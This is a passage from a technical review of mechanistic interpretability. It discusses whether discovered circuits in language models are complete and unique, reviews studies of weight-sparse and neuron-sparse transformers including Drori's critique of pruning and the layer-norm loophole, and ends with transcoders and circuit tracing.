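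The removal test can still find omissions. If the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed, the model has another way to produce it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also reran the discovery method on what was left after removing the circuit, and found almost nothing in four models. However, a backup may depend on parts of the removed circuit. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads also feed the backup name movers, so removing the whole indirect-object circuit could disable its backups too. Removing one group of heads at a time is more likely to expose them.

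Wang and colleagues' test is also better for finding faults than for certifying a circuit. A large gap for a single subset K proves that the circuit and the model respond differently, but small gaps support the circuit only for the subsets tested. After finding a large gap, researchers should try both adding and removing components, because the score doesn't show which is needed. Like Gong and colleagues, they can also claim only that a circuit matches the model when a particular group of heads fails.

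## Uniqueness: several circuits for one behaviour

Since 2025, several groups have found that many circuits for one task can pass the same tests, so a circuit can be faithful and complete without being unique. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, as if their tests could determine a single circuit.

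Finding two circuits for one behaviour can mean three different things:

- The model contains redundant copies. If either circuit is removed, the other still does the job, as with the inputs to an OR gate.
- The circuits are different drawings of one mechanism. They contain different edges but perform the same computation.
- The explanations conflict. They imply different intermediate steps, as the Clock and the Pizza would if someone proposed both for the same network.

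### Every circuit in a tiny network

The surest way to count the circuits that pass a test is to try them all, which is only feasible in tiny networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for small MLPs trained on logical functions. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph as its own network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

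For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates. A neuron's output can be any number, so its apparent gate depends on where the reader draws the line between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron gives these outputs:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's output | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The neuron is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.3 and an AND gate if it is 0.7. A reading was valid if its gates fitted together from layer to layer. The average circuit had 536 valid readings.

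Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. They then copied those neurons' values from one input to another. If the match is right, the output should change as it would if the same swap were made in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. This is the clearest evidence of conflict, because the same network passed the test for two algorithms with different steps.

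The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

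These counts are high partly because the tests are easy to pass. XOR has four possible inputs, so a circuit has to get only four answers right, apart from some noise added to the inputs. A circuit in a language model has to handle far more inputs. But even a stricter test, copying values between inputs, left 159 matches. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't reduce the candidates to one either.

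### Two circuits in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has far too many subgraphs to enumerate, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for one circuit and then for another, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. For the indirect-object task they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero, yet the two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges found in either. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Pairs of circuits for several grammar tasks and for completing Python documentation overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

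Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that both circuits, unlike backup heads, are active in the intact model. However, their removal test is evidence against the circuits being independent copies. An independent copy would have kept working after they removed the first circuit, but accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's edges remained.

The circuits may well share something essential. Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone were more than 90 per cent accurate, although the researchers conclude that the circuits have no common core. Overlap counts every edge equally, so it can be tiny even when the shared edges account for most of the accuracy.

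They then reduced the 11 edges to three, which were still 86.7 per cent accurate. The three edges run from the input through the first MLP to one attention head, and then to the output. This path is probably not how GPT-2 normally does the task. The head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the scores of names they attend to. Here it receives only a value input and no input that determines where it attends, so it should attend to all words about equally. It would then lower the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other's, and the right name would score higher only because it occurs less often.

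In the full model, removing any one of these edges had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31 per cent. Searches that excluded all three edges failed on the whole task but succeeded when run separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. The model may handle the two orders differently, in which case a single circuit for the task would combine two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* allows for this by grouping examples that the model seems to process alike, then finding a circuit for each group.

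Circuits also become more alike when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues found circuits by training a mask. Circuits from different runs overlapped by as little as 6 per cent when they only had to choose the right name, but by at least 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

The researchers also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. To a first approximation, the model's answer depends on a sum of contributions from individual edges. Forty contributions have about a trillion subsets, so some very different subsets will have nearly the same sum. If the right name leads by a clear margin, small differences in the sum don't change the answer. This explains why many subgraphs can give the same answers, but it doesn't show whether the intact model uses them as separate mechanisms.

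### Different inputs, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, provides the best evidence that different circuits can describe the same mechanism. In its task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They searched for a circuit three times with each of these five word sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

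In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an overlap of 37 per cent. That looks like separate machinery for rare and common words, until one learns that repeated searches within a band overlapped by only 39 per cent. Three further tests pointed to a single mechanism:

- The researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band.
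- Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.
- In the same four models, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band. The model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from one band.

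They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms where two exist. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The circuits for copying words are not perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common ones, but circuits found with more common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They leave open whether the model contains redundant copies. To test this, they would have to ablate several circuits in the full model.

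### Different settings, different answers

How researchers search for a circuit also affects which one they find. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order in which one method checked the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested such choices on a much larger scale. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it varied the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the measure of behaviour, the size threshold, the prompt format and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

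A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, meant for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Each statement gave the layers that mattered most (early, middle or late) and how widely the computation was spread. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of combinations, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next, from 28 per cent, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

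Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they pointed to, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

Mahale disputes the conclusion of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. If the circuits all represented the same mechanism, they should get the same examples right and wrong. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, hardly more than if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.015.

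That is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these circuits can't do the task. The smallest were 51 per cent accurate, no better than guessing between two names. Mahale selected just over half of the circuits by how much damage removing them does, and a circuit can meet that criterion without being able to do the task alone. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by contrast, every circuit outside the smallest model kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale's results show that defensible settings can produce conflicting descriptions of GPT-2, but they don't show that GPT-2 has conflicting mechanisms.

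Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were about 95 per cent accurate. In the four larger models, the June study's circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples and had an average accuracy of 88 to 96 per cent. This agreement doesn't answer the objection, because circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The case for one mechanism therefore rests on the tests that exchanged edges and internal states, which Mahale did not run. Running them on Mahale's accurate circuits would be a fairer way to settle the dispute.

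### Alternatives within a group of neurons

Researchers sometimes show that a group of neurons matters by changing the neurons' values and observing that the model's answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked whether changing other neurons could have the same effect. One question given to the model was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", to which the answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the values of 12 chosen MLP neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model favoured Simba.

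Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases like this, while replacing 12 random neurons never changed it. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

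Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing results from one of the models, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new questions.

This pattern could arise without any redundant mechanism if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, so the 12 contain two separate groups that each do so. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Yavuz found that the real effects do roughly add up, so separate subsets may be portions of one combined effect.

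A group of neurons can also have many alternatives without holding relevant information. In a smaller model, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities. For eight of the ten questions, separate subsets could each produce at least half of that effect. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so there was no sign they carried information about the particular city.

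### Asking for more interventions

One response to all this is to test explanations on more interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to emotion in a dead fish, treats an explanation as a statistical model that has to predict a network's behaviour. Researchers choose a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain head were ablated. They also choose which explanations to allow and how to measure errors:

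error of an explanation = average over questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

D is the chosen measure of how far apart two answers are. An explanation is identifiable if it has a lower error than every other explanation, not counting those that differ from it only in ways the researchers agreed to ignore. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, adding questions can only rule out candidates. Requiring a circuit to predict what happens when any pair of heads is removed is a harder test than requiring it only to output the right person's name.

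This gives researchers a way to reject explanations that current tests accept, and it is the best available response when explanations conflict. But it doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will remain. Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches had already passed a demanding set of interventions, and nobody knows in advance which further interventions would distinguish them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't always settle the choice either, because two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other.

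When several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set. Nobody can list that set for a language model, but repeated searches can sample it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find. This recovers a more stable circuit, although agreement between runs of one method doesn't show that another method would find the same circuit.

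### Comparing algorithms instead of circuits

Another response is to stop looking for a single correct circuit and ask whether two models use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm:

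1. Make several variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Check whether two variants of one model have more similar internal states than a variant of each model. States are similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other.
3. Repeat this many times. The score is 0 if variants of the same model are always more similar, and 1 if that happens only half the time, so that the two models are indistinguishable.

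Sun and Toneva first tried this on six hand-written programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four programs sort the numbers and two count them, and 100 networks implemented each program. Scores were high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 on average against Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

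If the test works, different diagrams of one mechanism no longer matter, because they all count as the same interpretation. A researcher could also study a small model and apply the result to a larger equivalent one. But making the variants requires knowing which components are irrelevant. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to identify these components. If those circuits are incomplete, the variants may change the algorithm they were meant to preserve. The two model families also differ in architecture and training data, which could lower the score even if they used the same algorithm. Because the test compares whole models, it can't show which of two conflicting explanations of the same model is correct.

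## Training with sparse weights to keep circuits apart

Nobody trained GPT-2 or Llama to have readable circuits, and many of their components serve several tasks at once. To make circuits easier to read, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In ordinary models, which researchers call dense, almost all weights are nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes that a network may be easier to understand if it has many more neurons but each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

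### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by larger language models. After every training step, they keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and gradually keep fewer, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough for it to be kept.

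Sparsity also allows a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights. A full 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million nonzero weights, as does a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix with 1 per cent of its weights nonzero. The larger matrix can support ten times as many neurons, each with 100 connections instead of 1,000.

To test whether this produces simpler circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because that determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow its name.

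The nodes are very small: single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key or value, and single entries of the residual stream as a layer reads or writes them. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, the researchers freeze the model and train a mask over the nodes, minimising

task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ sets the price of a node. The method uses mean ablation, with averages over the training data. The researchers then adjust the circuit's size until its loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. This loss measures whether the circuit solves the task, and not whether it gives the same answers as the full model.

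### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its central steps are easy to follow:

1. At an opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP is positive whatever the kind of mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
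3. The same head copies the second neuron's signal to the last position. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The head's query seems to be a constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value for all the training data, the model's loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed it. The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers therefore hope that someone could find such a circuit by following the edges, without starting from a task. However, some of this circuit's nodes don't have a single meaning on ordinary code.

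### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". The circuit works like this:

1. The embedding marks every opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends to all tokens about equally, so its output is the average of these marks over the text so far. The model uses this average as a measure of depth.
3. A head in layer 4 acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, it raises the score of "]]".

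An average is a poor substitute for a count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] (wrong) |

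Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit, and the model made them. They confirmed the failure on long lists in the full, unpruned model and found that it closely followed the strength of the depth signal. This is much better evidence than a low task loss, because the prediction concerns inputs that they did not use to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar average. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids this problem by using the start marker.

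The bracket circuit is less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the published description leaves out 11 attention entries and 48 neurons that have another 1,217 edges. The researchers also simplified the circuit by hand. For example, layer 3 seemed only to amplify the depth signal from layer 2, so they removed layer 3's contribution and strengthened layer 2's. To check this, they replaced layer 3's signal in the full model with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the loss by 0.0007, while deleting layer 3's signal raised it by 0.004.

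Gao and colleagues also describe a circuit that uses two attention heads to track a variable's type. Suppose the code sets "current = set()" and uses "current" again later. The first head copies the name "current" to the position of "set()". At the later use, the second head uses that name to attend to "set()" and copies the type forward. They say that even where a circuit doesn't separate perfectly, their models tend to learn "partially interpretable computation graphs". They worked out only these three circuits in detail, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple.

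### Smaller circuits at a high price

The sparse model's circuits had, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Some of this difference may come from measuring circuit size in edges. Ten neurons that read from ten residual stream entries have 100 edges in a dense model, but only about 10 if one connection in ten is nonzero. A sparse circuit can therefore have far fewer edges without having fewer nodes.

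The researchers also tested whether the circuits were necessary by removing only a circuit's nodes from the model. Performance on the task collapsed, but poor circuits can also pass this test.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. Training on more data lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

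The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of similar ability, in both training and use. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they can't easily skip zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they rule out using the method to interpret a frontier model in full.

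They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its internal state into that of an existing four-layer dense model and back. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

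### A circuit for a task the model never learned

In February 2026 Jacob Drori, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the study with models trained on short stories. The first task was to follow a name with the right pronoun, as in "when Leo ran, he". The second was a simplified version of the indirect-object task, with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The third was to choose between a question mark and a full stop at the end of a sentence.

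Drori mostly reproduced the main result. For both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. For punctuation, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the sparse models' advantage doesn't depend on counting edges.

Drori then looked for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method does find real behaviour more easily. But because it can also find a small circuit for something the model doesn't do, a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence of how the model works.

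The circuits for real tasks also had problems. In the full model, one head finds the name by attending strongly to it from the last word. A pruned circuit for pronouns lost this step. It kept the head's values but none of its queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit could still do the task because the values it kept were large on names and close to zero elsewhere.

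Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and full models. One had negative values on female names in the pruned model, but positive values on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model. In the full model, its value at the end of a sentence didn't depend on which it was, so it couldn't have been helping to choose the punctuation.

The clearest failure came from prompts with two names. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. On those prompts, matching the first name's gender gives the same pronoun as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. For "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

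The full model can't have relied mainly on the second rule. When choosing between "him" and "her", it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on same-gender prompts and 89 per cent on the others. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits used the wrong rule despite their low loss on the pruning task, and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

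### The layer-norm loophole

Drori found that layer norm can make a pruned circuit perform better than it should. Layer norm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, so when pruning shrinks the stream, layer norm amplifies what is left, as it does in some cases of self-repair.

Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, and the whole stream has a length of 10. Dividing 5 by 10 gives a signal of 0.5 for the right answer. A researcher then removes nine of the ten nodes and most of the rest of the model, and the stream's length falls to 1. The remaining node still adds 0.5, and dividing by 1 leaves 0.5, so one node appears to contribute as much as all ten did. With the original divisor of 10, its signal is only 0.05.

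When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. More of the larger model's circuits then handled two-name prompts with same-gender names correctly, but fewer of the smaller model's did. Drori warns that this contrast may be partly luck, because all 100 runs for a given model and task shared one set of tuned settings. Either way, the loophole can't be the only reason pruning finds the wrong rule.

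### What the criticism leaves standing

Drori's results show that even if a small circuit in a sparse model solves a task, the model may not solve the task in that way. They don't refute the training method, as Drori also says. A model could have simple, well-separated circuits even if this kind of pruning often fails to find them.

The criticism also applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because they replaced removed nodes with averages. Drori mostly used zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, however, a circuit needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

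Pruning searches a vast number of circuits for those with the lowest loss, so it is likely to find circuits that unnatural average values help. Gao and colleagues argued that such values should harm a circuit much more often than they help it, which may be true of a circuit chosen at random. They also admit that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that uses resampling and requires values that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable.

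The evidence is strongest for the bracket circuit, which researchers used to predict an error that the full model then made. For most of the 20 tasks, the published evidence consists of the circuit's size, its low loss and the damage from removing it. Drori's critique leaves it in doubt whether the sixteenfold difference reflects how the models themselves compute. Settling this would require applying the same pruning method to sparse and dense models, and that method would have to find faithful circuits. One proposal is to test a circuit while an adversary chooses which nodes outside it to ablate.

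### Single weights over all inputs

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests, without pruning, what individual weights do across all of a model's training data. It covers Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, which is dense.

They set one MLP weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers score each rule by switching the weight on only where the rule holds:

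recovery = 1 − (added loss with the weight on only where the rule holds) / (added loss with the weight off everywhere)

They also calculate recovery with the weight on only where the rule does not hold, and call this the inverse. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere adds 10 units of loss. If 1 unit of that added loss remains when the weight is on only where the rule holds, recovery is 0.9. If 8 units remain when the weight is on only where the rule does not hold, the inverse is 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which here is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions.

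| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights. The strictest measure, in the last column, separates sparse from dense models most clearly. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. In that comparison, sparse training raised the share from 1.5 to 9.6 per cent. Gao and colleagues' model was trained on code, which may be easier than stories to describe with short rules.

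Part of the gap arises because dense models spread their computation over far more weights, so each weight has little effect and a rule for it is hard to confirm. But this is also a reason to prefer sparse models, in which a single weight is more often useful to study. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test.

Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models failed this test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which make up 98 or 99 per cent of the parameters and need no explanation.

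Some failures may come from the rules rather than the weights. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. A weight that depends on something further back, or on the meaning of a passage, would still fail.

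The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active on numbers, and its nine input weights have different rules, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. These rules are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they don't explain what the rest of the model does with the neuron's output.

### Sparse neurons instead of sparse weights

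Training can also limit how many neurons are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* describes a five-layer model with dense weights and 8,192 neurons in each MLP, trained on simple children's stories. At each token, the model keeps the values of the eight most active neurons in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

The readability test had a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responds to, then use the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated that neuron. Its answers were correct 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for a dense model that predicted text equally well; chance is 50 per cent. A dense model of the same width reached 67 per cent, so the improvement came mostly from sparsity rather than from having more neurons.

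The circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" at least 95 per cent of its original probability. Some respond to words such as "something" and "to", others to hunger, and the last ones promote "eat". Removing the 11 neurons cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth. Of 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the 95 per cent standard, and the median size was 12.

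Some of these circuits were far from complete. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons recovered 96 per cent of the probability of "mirror", but removing them from the full model still left the probability at 90 per cent of its original value. The model has other ways to reach the answer, so a small faithful circuit may not contain everything the model uses, even if its neurons are readable.

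These circuits also support a weaker claim than those in the weight-sparse models, because each one explains a single prediction rather than a task, and the attention heads stay in place outside the circuit. Since the researchers set all other neurons to zero, the layer-norm loophole may make some circuits look better than they are.

The researchers also used this model to study superposition directly. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, which has 8,192 neurons. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing when a network has to do the same work with fewer neurons.

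### Removing weights after training

Another way to get sparse weights, which takes less compute, is to train a dense model normally and then delete most of its weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this also gives simpler circuits in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The main model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of its weights, trained it further to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes.

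Zhang took Drori's objections into account. Each circuit had to reproduce the full model's decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang also prevented the layer norm from amplifying the remaining signals, and compared circuits only at sizes where they matched their models equally well.

These precautions made a difference. When Zhang trained circuits on labels instead, the circuits could learn to assign photographs of one class to an unrelated class with 92.9 per cent accuracy, much as in Drori's nonsense task. Holding the layer norm's divisors fixed lowered the accuracy of label-trained circuits by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model and by 11.3 points in the model with 90 per cent of its weights removed. Because the loophole affected the dense model more, it can distort comparisons between sparse and dense models.

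| | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights (higher is more modular) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Share of nodes in a class's circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Nodes shared by nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

The first row shows how much more cleanly the weights divide into clusters than those of a shuffled copy. By that measure, pruning made the model much more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger and no more separate. They contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense model's, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights everywhere. Counting edges would therefore have wrongly suggested that the decisions had become much simpler.

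The circuits seem meaningful. Zhang took a model that had lost 70 per cent of its weights without further training, and restored the deleted weights that belonged to one class's circuit, as identified in the dense model. Over all 100 classes, this undid 93 per cent of the damage to the model's confidence in the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or at random, undid at most 42 per cent. A learned mask can therefore locate what a decision depends on, at least with these precautions.

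The result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because their models were sparse during training. Zhang suggests that such training can organise a model's computation around the few connections available, whereas later pruning only deletes weights from one that is already organised. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead rewrites a dense model's weights as products of sparse matrices, which replaces the original units with new ones. Drori's node counts fit Zhang's suggestion, but they come from the pruning method that Drori criticised. A better test would be to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start and examine its circuits with the same precautions.

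## Taking apart a dense model after training

Training with sparse weights takes a lot of compute, and it produces a new model instead of explaining an existing one. Researchers therefore also look for separable parts in dense models after training. One approach replaces the MLP layers with layers whose units are easier to interpret. Another splits the weights into small pieces.

### Replacing the MLP layers

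A transcoder is a stand-in for an MLP layer. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, called features, and only a few of them are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders because earlier kinds of learned features usually combined a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. A circuit traced through all those neurons either becomes unmanageably large or mixes what is true of one input with what is true in general. A transcoder bypasses the neurons, so the connection between two features in different layers is a simple product of weights.

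At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(encoder × residual stream at layer ℓ)
MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ sum of (decoder × features) over all layers up to ℓ

The encoder and decoder are matrices of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million and 235. The reconstructed MLP outputs had normalised errors of about 11.5 per cent in the smaller model and 21.7 per cent in Haiku.

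These errors build up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure doesn't include easy cases.

### A graph for one prompt

A replacement that agrees with the model half the time can't be trusted to explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections:

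1. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. These differences become error nodes, which feed into later nodes but have no inputs of their own and no interpretation.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the layer norm's divisors at the values they had on this prompt.

The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, since random features would also match, with larger error nodes.

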